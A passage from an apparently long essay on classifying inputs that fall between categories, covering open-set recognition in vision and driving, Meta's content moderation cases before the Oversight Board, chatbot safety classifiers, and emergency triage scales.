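$$\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_c).$$

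This is a close relative of the feature density that separated clothes from digits so well in the experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues.

### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on raw scores work by responding to the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of new ones, which they call the familiarity hypothesis. A network that has learned to recognise wheels, windows and legs gives lower scores when it detects none of them, and it may have no feature for whatever is there instead.

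Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, offer some support for this. They used a network that shows which parts of an image account for its output, and treated the unexplained remainder as a sign of novelty. Adding this signal to a familiarity score cut the number of missed anomalies by up to 40 percent on difficult tests, which suggests that the familiarity score alone did not capture all the evidence of novelty. The gain varied a lot. Compared with a leading familiarity-based method, AUROC rose only from 0.991 to 0.993 on one set of new classes. For small defects in otherwise normal objects, it rose from 0.864 to 0.893, although a method specialised in such defects reached 0.991.

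In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake new categories for very similar known ones, and to do so with high confidence.

If the hypothesis holds, a detector may fail to flag an object that combines familiar categories. A person pushing a bicycle has a head, legs, wheels and handlebars, all of which a driving network has learned, so no familiar feature is missing. This is an inference, because the hypothesis concerns objects from new categories, not combinations of old ones. Three experiments come close to testing it, but their results conflict.

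The most direct test of what open-set recognition misses is in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which used generated images of everyday objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. Every part was familiar and only the arrangement was wrong. Maximum logit and energy, two scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs, had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.59 on these images, not much better than guessing. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary objects, maximum logit also accepted 92 percent of the impossible ones.

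Liu and colleagues' own method reached 0.94. It lists the parts each class should have, finds them in the image, and compares their appearance and layout with those of reference images. But it still accepted 46 percent of the impossible objects at the same kind of threshold. It processed only 1.5 images a second, far too few for a moving car, partly because it used tools chosen to make the comparison fair.

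In Bendale and Boult's tests, however, OpenMax often rejected images containing several objects. It rejected a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, with a jeep, but accepted each object when the researchers cropped the picture around it. The full picture's scores did not match the typical pattern of either class.

The third experiment used ImageNet pictures for which people had accepted more than one label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that several kinds of detector gave these pictures clearly higher uncertainty than other familiar images. This result counts against the inference, and against the arithmetic in the table above, which assumes that a second object adds a second high score. Networks trained on one label per picture probably learn to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the others, so a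 picture of two objects may get a lower score for each.

However, a detector could react to both the multi-label pictures and pictures of new classes without distinguishing between them. When Li and colleagues compared the two groups, AUROC was only about 0.6.

A picture of a lizard and a jeep contains two separate objects, while a cup with an internal handle is one object with its parts in the wrong place. A person pushing a bicycle falls between these cases, because the person and bicycle are separate but overlap and move together. None of the three experiments tested such a case. The result would also depend on the training data. A network trained on thousands of images of people pushing bicycles would probably classify another as familiar, which would be correct if they were all labeled "person".

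### The wrong question

Li and colleagues used the multi-label pictures in a broader argument about what detectors measure. They say that detectors based on class scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to give, while those based on features measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. They argue that neither kind tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

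One demonstration used a network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks. That task did not require telling cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.54. A better distance measure could not have helped much, because the network had never computed the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

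Even when useful features exist, a designer may not know which they are. Li and colleagues found that restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most relevant directions improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse for others.

In tests on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on class scores accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. The problem also occurs with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96 percent of the time on familiar material, but more than 90 percent of the examples from two other text collections passed as familiar.

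They also examined the usual remedies:

- Adding an "unseen" class helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- Training the network to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images improved detection on most tests. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should still have recognised.
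- Comparing several networks, the approach that separates ambiguity from lack of training, became less useful as the training data grew. With enough data the networks agree with one another, and they can agree about unfamiliar inputs too.
- Larger networks trained on more data did better, but progress was slow. By the researchers' estimate, no detector using the largest one's features could have come within 5 percentage points of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test, because some unfamiliar images had features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

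These results show that the detectors offer no guarantee, but they may still be useful. A network's uncertainty measures how unsure it is between known categories rather than whether an input is new, though the two often go together. Li and colleagues accept that some detectors get reasonable results on standard tests. Their argument applies best to new objects that closely resemble known ones and to familiar inputs that are ambiguous, and inputs that fall between categories are often one or the other.

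### Using more of the evidence

Improved methods have recovered some of the missing information. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a network computes a class score by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Many weights are close to zero, because a feature that helps identify one class is irrelevant to another. An unfamiliar object may activate those features strongly, but the near-zero weights remove most of the evidence before it reaches the score.

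COSTARR therefore uses the features both before and after weighting. It joins the list of features, $F$, to the item-by-item product $F \odot W_m$, where $W_m$ is the list of weights for the winning class $m$. It then measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the direction of this combined list matches the average for class $m$, and multiplies the result by the highest raw score, rescaled to the same range. It rejects the input if the final number is low.

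For one ImageNet class, the average raw score was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images the network most confidently assigned to it. The corresponding COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, a much wider gap. Across five networks and four sets of unfamiliar images, COSTARR was the most accurate of the six methods compared, though some of the gains were modest. The figures below show overall accuracy, including correct rejections, for NINCO, a set of images chosen to contain no ImageNet classes. The researchers set the threshold in advance on other images.

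| Method | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.641 | 0.723 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| PostMax, an earlier leading method | 0.623 | 0.758 |
| COSTARR | 0.693 | 0.788 |

COSTARR partly addresses the objection that detectors ignore useful features. But it can't supply features that a network never learned, so the network that confused dogs with cats would probably still confuse them.

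The method could in principle help with composites. If a system classifies a person pushing a bicycle as "person", the bicycle's features should pull the combined list away from the average for people. But Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on images of new classes, not on mixtures of known ones.

They also give a reason to be careful with published error rates. Places and Textures are commonly used as unfamiliar data, but an earlier audit found that 59.5 percent of the images in Places and 20 percent of those in Textures overlapped with ImageNet's classes. A detector that accepts such an image may be right, but the test counts this as an error. Li and colleagues used Textures in some of their experiments, so their detectors may be somewhat better than those results suggest. Their figure of about 0.6 for multi-label pictures came from a different set.

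Another approach is to create artificial unknowns during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues object to a single "unknown" class because it forces animals and vehicles, for example, into one group. They create a separate artificial unknown for each known class by blending an image of that class with the average of images from the others. This raised AUROC to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on TinyImageNet, only slightly better than the strongest earlier methods. The blends look like several photographs printed on top of one another, unlike a real in-between case such as a person beside a bicycle, so training a network to reject them may not help with such cases.

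### Leaves and road obstacles

Shah's experiments show how much open-set recognition depends on the task. The known classes were healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, and the unfamiliar images showed cars, textures and flowers. Like diagnosis from medical images, diagnosis from leaf photographs involves a short list of conditions and many possible irrelevant inputs.

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
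|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Energy, same network | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Further training to widen the energy gap | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Added "unknown" class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Softmax was worse than guessing for cars and flowers. The yes-or-no outputs did much better, and their training included no unfamiliar images. The last two methods were trained with 1,600 unfamiliar images, none from the test sets.

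The near-perfect result for an "unknown" class came from a very different task from the one Li and colleagues studied, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. All five known classes are apple leaves, so "not an apple leaf" is fairly easy to learn. A driving network's known classes include people, vehicles, buildings and plants, and the objects outside that list have little in common. The leaf task was also easier because Shah removed the composite cases, leaves with more than one disease, on the grounds that overlapping classes make it harder to define what counts as familiar.

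Tests on road footage are harder. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards usually missing from training data, including kangaroos, wild boars, drifting plastic bags and smoke. The collection also records how the drivers reacted, which gives some indication of how serious each hazard was, whatever its class.

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *DriveOSS*. They drove a car with a lidar and six cameras through streets, car parks and industrial areas in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. Some scenes contained real objects outside the 19 known classes, such as cardboard boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts. The researchers placed some of these on or beside the road and came across others by chance. All the networks learned only from the known classes.

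The standard scores depended heavily on the network. Across five networks, AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 for maximum softmax, from 0.35 to 0.76 for maximum logit, and from 0.38 to 0.75 for energy. Adding cameras to the lidar gave no consistent improvement. The best detector, LIDO, which learns its own features for the purpose, reached 0.92.

LIDO had a serious problem with false alarms despite its AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold where it caught 95 percent of the lidar points on unknown objects, it also flagged 33 percent of the points on known ones. Li and colleagues' figure of 60 percent is not comparable because it measures the opposite error, unfamiliar images that pass as familiar. Unknown objects are small and rare, averaging about 300 points per lidar frame. With a threshold chosen on separate scenes, correctly flagged points made up only about 1 percent of the points that LIDO flagged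 or should have flagged. There were roughly 90 errors for each correctly flagged point, and probably almost all of them were false alarms.

Rejection also made LIDO worse at recognizing known classes, reducing its average overlap with the correct labels in the test scenes from 41 percent to 23 percent. A car would barely move if it braked for every flagged point, but it might miss a small obstacle if it ignored isolated points. Grouping points into objects and tracking them over time could remove many false alarms, but DriveOSS evaluates each frame separately.

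### The five kinds of case

Open-set methods are designed to detect inputs that fit none of the classes. They work fairly well when such an input is very different from everything in the training data, and much less well when it resembles a known class. Detection also helps only if the system then responds appropriately, and Bendale and Boult leave the choice of response to the system's designer. Uber's software already had a class, "other", for objects it could not identify, and it treated them as stationary. Even a perfect open-set detector that assigned Elaine Herzberg to that class would therefore not have made the car brake any earlier.

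Inputs with ambiguous features, near the boundary between known classes, pose a different problem from inputs whose class was absent in training. Dietterich (2021) lists the two separately in his lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*. A threshold on maximum softmax, the older reject option, can catch ambiguous inputs, but like softmax entropy it does not separate them from unfamiliar ones.

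Detectors often flag composites that show two separate objects, but they mostly miss those that put familiar parts in the wrong arrangement. If a scheme allows several labels for one input, many composites need no detector, because the system should simply report both classes.

Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs one image or lidar frame at a time don't address objects whose category changes. A cyclist looks familiar while riding and may look just as familiar after getting off. The detector might flag a few frames in between, but that would not show that the cyclist and the pedestrian are the same person.

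Improving these methods cannot resolve cases that depend on context, such as the kitchen knife in the X-rayed bag. The knife is a familiar object, so a detector that flagged it as unfamiliar would be wrong.

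## Content moderation: posts that fit two rules or none

Instagram may allow or forbid a photograph of a bare chest depending on the caption, a surgical scar or the gender of the person in it. As with the kitchen knife in the X-rayed bag, moderators can't classify such a photograph from the image alone. Their rules are easier to examine than a robotaxi's because the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram, publishes its reasoning at length and often quotes Meta's internal instructions to reviewers. Readers can often tell from these documents whether a mistake came from the written rules or from the software that learned them.

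### From a written rule to a removed post

Moderation on a large platform typically involves seven steps:

1. Staff write a policy, often with a short public version and a longer internal one for reviewers.
2. People label example posts according to the policy.
3. A classifier learns from the labels and scores each new post.
4. Staff set thresholds for the scores, such as removing a post above 0.95 and sending it to a reviewer between 0.7 and 0.95.
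5. Software removes the post, labels it, queues it for review or leaves it alone.
6. Human reviewers judge the queued posts and some of those that users report.
7. Users can appeal. On Facebook and Instagram, they can take a case to the Oversight Board if Meta rejects their appeal.

Moderation of a post that crosses categories can fail at almost any of these steps. Two policies may treat the same feature differently, or no policy may cover it. If annotators give each example a single label, the classifier can't learn that a picture is both nudity and medical advice.

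A platform that automatically removes posts above a score threshold can miss exceptions to its rules. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a nudity classifier gives a photograph of a breast tumour a score of 0.97. The score may be right about the nudity, but the photograph is removed before anyone checks whether a medical exception applies. Sending only posts with uncertain scores to reviewers doesn't help, because this photograph's score is high.

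### Black children and white men

In 2017 Facebook had a written rule for groups that belonged to two classes. Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, described a slide that Facebook used to train reviewers. The company asked them whether its rules protected female drivers, black children or white men from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

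Facebook deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only when they targeted a protected category. The protected categories were race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If a group combined a protected category with an unprotected one, Facebook called the group a subset and gave users more freedom to attack it. Black children, for example, lost protection because age was not a protected category, as ProPublica explained in a later article.

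The last row of this table is an added example:

| Group | First trait protected? | Second trait protected? | Group protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Yes (race) | Yes (sex) | Yes |
| Black children | Yes (race) | No (age) | No |
| Female drivers | Yes (sex) | No (driving) | No |
| Teenage drivers | No (age) | No (driving) | No |

Facebook had joined the traits with "and", so a group lost protection if any one of its traits was unprotected. With "or", the first three groups would all have been protected. Under the "and" rule, Facebook left up a post in which a US congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, but deleted a Black Lives Matter activist's post that called all white people racist.

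According to Angwin and Grassegger's source, Facebook adopted the rule because some subsets, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech. An "or" rule would also have shielded male politicians and Russian generals from harsh criticism. Facebook added more classes to handle some of the hard cases. For example, it made migrants "quasi-protected", so users could call them "filthy" but not "filth".

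Any reviewer who had seen the slide would have known how to handle attacks on black children. Black children belonged to both a protected class and an unprotected one, and the scheme treated such combinations as unprotected. A classifier that learned this rule perfectly would have left up attacks on them every time.

### A medical picture under a nudity rule

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

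The written rules allowed this post. Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied on Instagram, banned uncovered female nipples but made an explicit exception for breast cancer awareness, and Facebook agreed that the post qualified. The post was removed because Facebook's software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese.

The rules made the mistake harder for the user to understand. The removal notice cited Instagram's own, shorter guidelines, which allowed photographs of breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but did not mention breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board took up the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, partly because the post was down during the October awareness campaign it was made for.

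Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in July 2021 the company introduced software that was better at using text to recognise posts about breast cancer. During one 30-day period in 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many of these the reviewers allowed, so 2,500 is an upper limit on the mistakes avoided in that group.

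The Oversight Board later overturned the removal of another breast cancer awareness post. It noted that Meta had declined the Board's earlier recommendation to let users appeal automated nudity decisions to a human.

### A topless couple and a rule for two sexes

A US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary posted two photographs on Instagram, one in 2021 and one in 2022. Both were bare-chested in the first and one was bare-chested in the second, with tape or hands covering their nipples. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards surgery to give one of them a flatter chest. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation.

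The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) explains how a surgery fundraiser could be classified as sexual solicitation. The solicitation rule required both an offer or request for sex and something sexually suggestive. Meta's internal guidance for reviewers defined both parts much more broadly than its public rule did. A link to a fundraising page could technically count as an offer, and covering a woman's breasts with hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. Meta's nudity policy allowed topless photographs if the nipples were covered, so a photograph that complied with that policy could still be treated as evidence of solicitation.

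The nudity policy was also hard to apply because it treated male and female nipples differently. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex from a photograph, then their gender identity, and sometimes assess visible scarring. Under the guidance, they had to apply the stricter rules for women if the context was unclear and the person looked female. No classifier could decide such cases from the picture alone because, as the Board pointed out, the same image would be forbidden if a cisgender woman posted it and allowed if the person identified as non-binary.

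Meta called the removals enforcement errors and restored the posts. The Board agreed that neither post broke the public rules, but found the nudity standard unworkable. Meta had acknowledged that an "overly-technical application" of its internal guidance led reviewers to remove posts that weren't soliciting sex. Even software that reproduced its training labels perfectly might therefore have removed these posts, if the labels came from reviewers who followed that guidance literally.

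Repeated review made removal more likely. Reviewers cleared the first post after three users reported it, then removed it after a fourth report. They cleared the second post twice and removed it at the third review. A post that is kept can be reported again, but a removal is final unless the user appeals, so adding reviewers in this way does not average out their mistakes. If each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly removing a borderline post, four reviews give it a 59 percent chance of removal ($1 - 0.8^4$).

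It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. Between April and June 2022, Meta restored the post in 21 percent of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all removals.

The Board asked for clear criteria that did not discriminate by sex or gender, though its members disagreed about whether the nudity rule should ignore sex altogether. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, Meta accepted all three of the Board's recommendations only in part. It promised an internal human rights review and said it would align its internal solicitation guidance with the public rule, but it did not commit to dropping the distinction between the sexes. It argued that allowing all nudity could lead to more sharing of intimate images without consent.

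Meta also said it had updated the nudity policy more than 13 times in five years. Its attempts to separate medical, artistic and political nudity from other kinds had produced the long lists that the Board found confusing. Each new exception covers one kind of in-between case but adds another boundary for reviewers to apply.

### Videos that condemn what they show

A similar conflict between public and internal rules affected two videos from late 2025. In one, a woman on a bus in India films a man trying to grope her and confronts him. In the other, a woman on a bus in Brazil films a man holding his genitals through his clothes. Both captions raised concerns about women's safety. Meta removed both videos under its rules against sexual exploitation, then restored them with age limits and warning screens after the Board selected the cases.

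In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* found that the reviewers had followed their instructions. The public policy recognised that survivors need to share their experiences. But under the internal guidance, a video of public masturbation that identified the man broke the rules even if the person posting it meant to condemn him, so more reviewers or a better classifier would have produced the same result.

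The Indian video was different because Meta had a suitable exception, for posts that raise awareness. The company's policy experts and a reviewer with regional expertise had judged that the video didn't qualify, but Meta later decided that it met every condition. Meta had applied the exception incorrectly, and several levels of human review failed to catch the mistake.

### An edited video that no rule covered

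In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, as she had asked him to. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post, but Meta left it up.

Meta checked the post against three policies, as Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* explains. The hate speech policy didn't apply because the post did not attack Biden for a protected trait, and the bullying policy allowed criminal allegations against adults. The manipulated media policy applied only if four things were true:

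| Condition for removal | The Biden clip |
|---|---|
| It is a video | Yes |
| Someone made or altered it with AI | No |
| It makes a person appear to say words they did not say | No |
| It is likely to mislead an average viewer | No, because the loop is obvious |

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up but called the company's policy "incoherent". Video edited without AI can mislead as much as video edited with it, and so can a fake voice recording. The Board asked Meta to cover audio, and video of people doing things they never did, regardless of how the material was made. It also asked Meta to label such material instead of removing it when it broke no other rule.

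Meta wrote its manipulated media policy in 2020, when realistic AI-generated material was rare and the main worry was video. In *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, Bickert (2024), the company's head of content policy, announced that Meta would start labeling AI-generated video, audio and images in May 2024 and stop removing posts under the old rule in July. The Oversight Board welcomed the announcement in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*.

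The new scheme soon produced in-between cases too. Photographs that people had lightly retouched with AI tools carried the same hidden signals as fully generated ones, so Meta labelled them "Made with AI". In July it changed the label to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu when AI had only edited the content. This made the label less prominent on retouched photographs but required Meta to distinguish editing from generation.

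Meta considered the Board's recommendations fully implemented. But it still applied its ordinary label only when it found signs of AI or users disclosed its use, so the looped Biden clip wouldn't have received one. A more prominent label also covered other kinds of digital alteration, but only in material with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

A video from November 2025 appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. She had never said this, and the video seemed to be AI-generated. Meta's old rule covered this kind of fake, unless the poorly synchronised sound made it obvious that the video was fake. The councillor reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board asked about it. Meta then decided that, under its new approach, the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

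In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published in September 2026, members disagreed about how to classify the video. Meta read its words as an accusation against some refugees, much like the 2017 distinction between Muslims and "radicalized" Muslims. A majority of the Board thought the video accused refugees as a whole and was therefore hate speech, and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought its target was the councillor's supposed opinions. The case seems to lie between categories, since people who had studied the same rules and video classified it differently.

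Most Board members also thought that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. In March 2026, the Oversight Board had already criticised Meta for relying on users to disclose AI videos and on staff reviews that seldom took place (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). By September, the Board was calling the rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Labels can cover more in-between cases than removal can, and a wrong label does less damage than a wrong removal, but labels only help if the platform applies them.

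### Faults that a perfect classifier would repeat

If a classifier always gave the answer that the written rules required, it would have corrected only some of these decisions:

| Post | Main fault | Result with a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on black children | Written rule | Stays up |
| Breast cancer symptoms | Classifier | Stays up, as it should |
| Topless couple | Internal guidance broader than the public rule | Depends on which version it learned |
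| Harassment on the Indian bus | Reviewers' judgement | Stays up with a warning |
| Harassment on the Brazilian bus | Internal guidance stricter than the public rule | Wrongly removed if it learned the internal guidance |
| Looped Biden clip | Written rule | Stays up without a label |
| Scottish councillor | Doubtful under the rules | No agreed answer |

Only the breast cancer case clearly began with the classifier. The Board chooses cases that raise wider questions about Meta's policies, so its cases don't indicate how often classifiers cause moderation errors.

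The seven cases also cross categories to different degrees. The breast cancer post combined nudity with medical advice, but it was a clear case that was misclassified, because anyone who knew the rules could have told which one should prevail. The Biden clip was also a clear case, because everyone agreed it fell outside the rule. The dispute was about whether the rule should have covered it.

### The case for rigid rules

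Facebook once used a much looser scheme. Dave Willner told Angwin and Grassegger that when he joined its content team in 2008, the rulebook was a single page that ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made reviewers uncomfortable. Willner reviewed about 15,000 photographs a day, or one every two seconds over an eight-hour shift. He found the rules too vague for the job and later oversaw a 15,000-word rulebook.

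The strongest argument for such a rulebook is that it makes reviewers more consistent. The players who disagreed widely about vehicles in a park had a one-sentence rule, and reviewers who rely on their own discomfort would probably disagree even more. Detailed rules also make it possible to check reviewers' work. Facebook audited every reviewer each week, according to Monika Bickert, and such an audit needs a correct answer to compare each decision with.

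In the breast cancer case, the Board accepted that software may need to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent immediately, because the damage is irreparable. Leaving every doubtful picture up until a person has reviewed it would keep some of those images online for longer. The Board still wanted users to be able to appeal to a human afterwards, and it wanted Meta to remove such images under the rules on exploitation, so that it would not need a broad nudity rule to catch them.

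Users can also learn from a fixed rule what they may post, but only if the company publishes it. In 2017 Facebook kept its detailed rules secret and usually didn't tell people which one they had broken. Meta later said it withheld detailed examples for its solicitation policy because people could use them to get around it. As a result, the couple on Instagram had no way to know that a fundraising link could count as an offer of sex.

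Written rules are also easier to challenge. Journalists could use a training slide to show that Facebook's rules didn't protect black children. If reviewers had relied on their own discomfort instead, the same bias could have existed without any document to prove it. The Board's criticism of Meta is consistent with this, since it asked for clearer criteria and for rules that distinguish posts by the harm they do, such as misleading voters, rather than by the tool used to make them.

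### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run chatbots use similar classifiers to screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Each classifier sorts unsafe text into categories called a harm taxonomy, and these taxonomies differ. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 14 categories, including one for false information about how and when to vote, but none for harassment. OpenAI's moderation service has a category for harassment but none for elections. A false polling date therefore fits a category only in Llama Guard 3, and an insult that mentions no protected trait fits one only in OpenAI's service.

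A classifier that makes no mistakes under its own policy can still look mediocre on a test labelled under another taxonomy. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 messages are labelled harmful, 40 of them for harassment. A classifier with no harassment category can catch at most 160 of the 200, or 80 percent. If it also flags 50 messages for false polling dates that the test counts as harmless, only 160 of its 210 flags, or 76 percent, will count as correct.

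A low score in a test like this reflects both the classifier's errors and the differences between the schemes. Researchers can separate them by having people relabel the same messages under the classifier's own policy. If the score recovers, the schemes differ, and more training on the old labels would not help. If it stays low, the classifier has trouble applying its own policy.

Some newer classifiers read the policy each time they run. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, a developer supplies a written policy along with the text to judge, and the model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing the document, without collecting new labels and retraining the model. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that this kind of reasoning is slow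 and expensive to run on everything a large platform carries.

This approach should reduce mismatches between taxonomies, because a developer can give the model whichever scheme the test or the platform uses. It may also handle exceptions better than a classifier trained only to detect nudity or slurs, if the model receives the relevant context as text. But a model that faithfully followed Facebook's 2017 policy would still leave black children unprotected, and one that followed the 2020 policy on manipulated media would allow the Biden clip.

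In the topless couple's case, the model's verdict would depend on whether the developer supplied Meta's public solicitation rule or its internal guidance. If the model received both, its reasoning might reveal the contradiction between them, which an ordinary classifier's score can't do. Someone at Meta would still have to decide which version should apply.

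## Medical triage: patients who fit no single complaint or urgency level

A triage nurse uses written rules to give every patient an urgency level within minutes, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. A patient may have two complaints at once, or only a vague one, such as feeling weak. About one emergency patient in seven has only a vague complaint, according to *Non-specific complaints in the ambulance*.

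### How a patient gets an urgency level

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94 percent of US emergency departments. The nurse asks up to four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the patient gets level 1.
2. Is this a high-risk presentation? If so, level 2.
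3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
4. If the answer was two or more, are the vital signs dangerous? If so, the nurse considers level 2, and otherwise assigns level 3.

Resources are tests and treatments such as laboratory analysis, X-rays and intravenous fluids. The nurse counts types of resource, so three blood tests count as one, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives the example of a 58-year-old man who needs several resources. He moves up to level 2 because his heart rate is 114, his oxygen saturation is below 90 percent and he is taking 26 breaths a minute.

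The scheme assigns levels 1 and 2 according to the danger the patient is in, but levels 3 to 5 mostly according to how much work the patient's care will require.

The Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, starts from the complaint. The Manchester Triage Group's *Emergency Triage* contains about fifty flow charts, and the nurse proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the chart that best matches the main complaint, such as chest pain or headache.
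2. Read down its list of signs, called discriminators, which starts with the most urgent.
3. Stop at the first one that applies. It determines which of five levels the patient gets.

Each Manchester level has a target waiting time, whereas ESI sets none.

Suppose a patient has both a headache and a painful ankle. Under ESI, the nurse adds up the resources needed for both. Under the Manchester system, the nurse has to pick the chart for one complaint. Some discriminators, such as severe pain or heavy bleeding, appear on many charts, which limits the harm if the nurse picks the less important complaint, but signs specific to the other complaint may go unchecked.

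A patient who just feels weak doesn't clearly fit any of Manchester's specific charts, so the system provides a residual one called "unwell adult". ESI doesn't need such a chart, but the answer to its second question, whether the patient is high-risk, then depends heavily on the nurse's judgement. Finding the cause of weakness usually takes several kinds of test, so a patient who doesn't seem high-risk will tend to end up at level 3.

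### Five million emergency visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020.

Five emergency doctors and three nurses first agreed on what counted as a mistake. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if the patient later needed a critical intervention, such as help with breathing, and as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two resources. When members of the team checked 200 records without knowing the algorithm's classifications, they agreed with them 96 percent of the time.

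By these definitions, nurses mistriaged 32.2 percent of visits, overtriaging 28.9 percent and undertriaging 3.3 percent. Undertriage is more serious than the 3.3 percent rate makes it seem, because few patients are critically ill. Only 65.9 percent of patients with high-acuity needs received level 1 or 2.

Of the most critically ill patients, 60.9 percent had received a triage level less urgent than 1. Most of these were at level 2, one step too low, but 14.1 percent of all the most critically ill patients were at level 3 or lower.

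The largest group of undertriaged patients were assigned level 3 but should have been level 2. In many of these cases, the evidence of undertriage was a dose of concentrated glucose, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. A diabetic patient's risk may therefore depend on a prescription rather than the complaint, which makes this a context-dependent case. Sax and colleagues suggest using the hospital's records to flag such patients to the nurse.

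The study doesn't show how many of the mistakes involved patients who fell between categories. Two of its examples are strokes assigned to level 4 and septic shock assigned to level 3. Both conditions clearly belong at a more urgent level, so either the nurse missed the signs or they appeared later. Black patients were 18.5 percent more likely than white patients to be undertriaged, after adjustment for vital signs and other factors. Biased judgement would explain that difference better than a gap in the scheme would.

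The definitions also rely on hindsight. A nurse can't know how many tests a doctor will order, and doctors differ about twofold in how many they use. Sax and colleagues tested version 4 of ESI, so their results don't apply directly to version 5, which came out in 2023. The new version kept the basic algorithm but dropped two questions from the high-risk step because, according to the Emergency Nurses Association, some nurses had been setting levels based on how many beds were free.

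Nurses also disagree with one another. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* cites agreement scores from 0.46 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Patients who only feel weak

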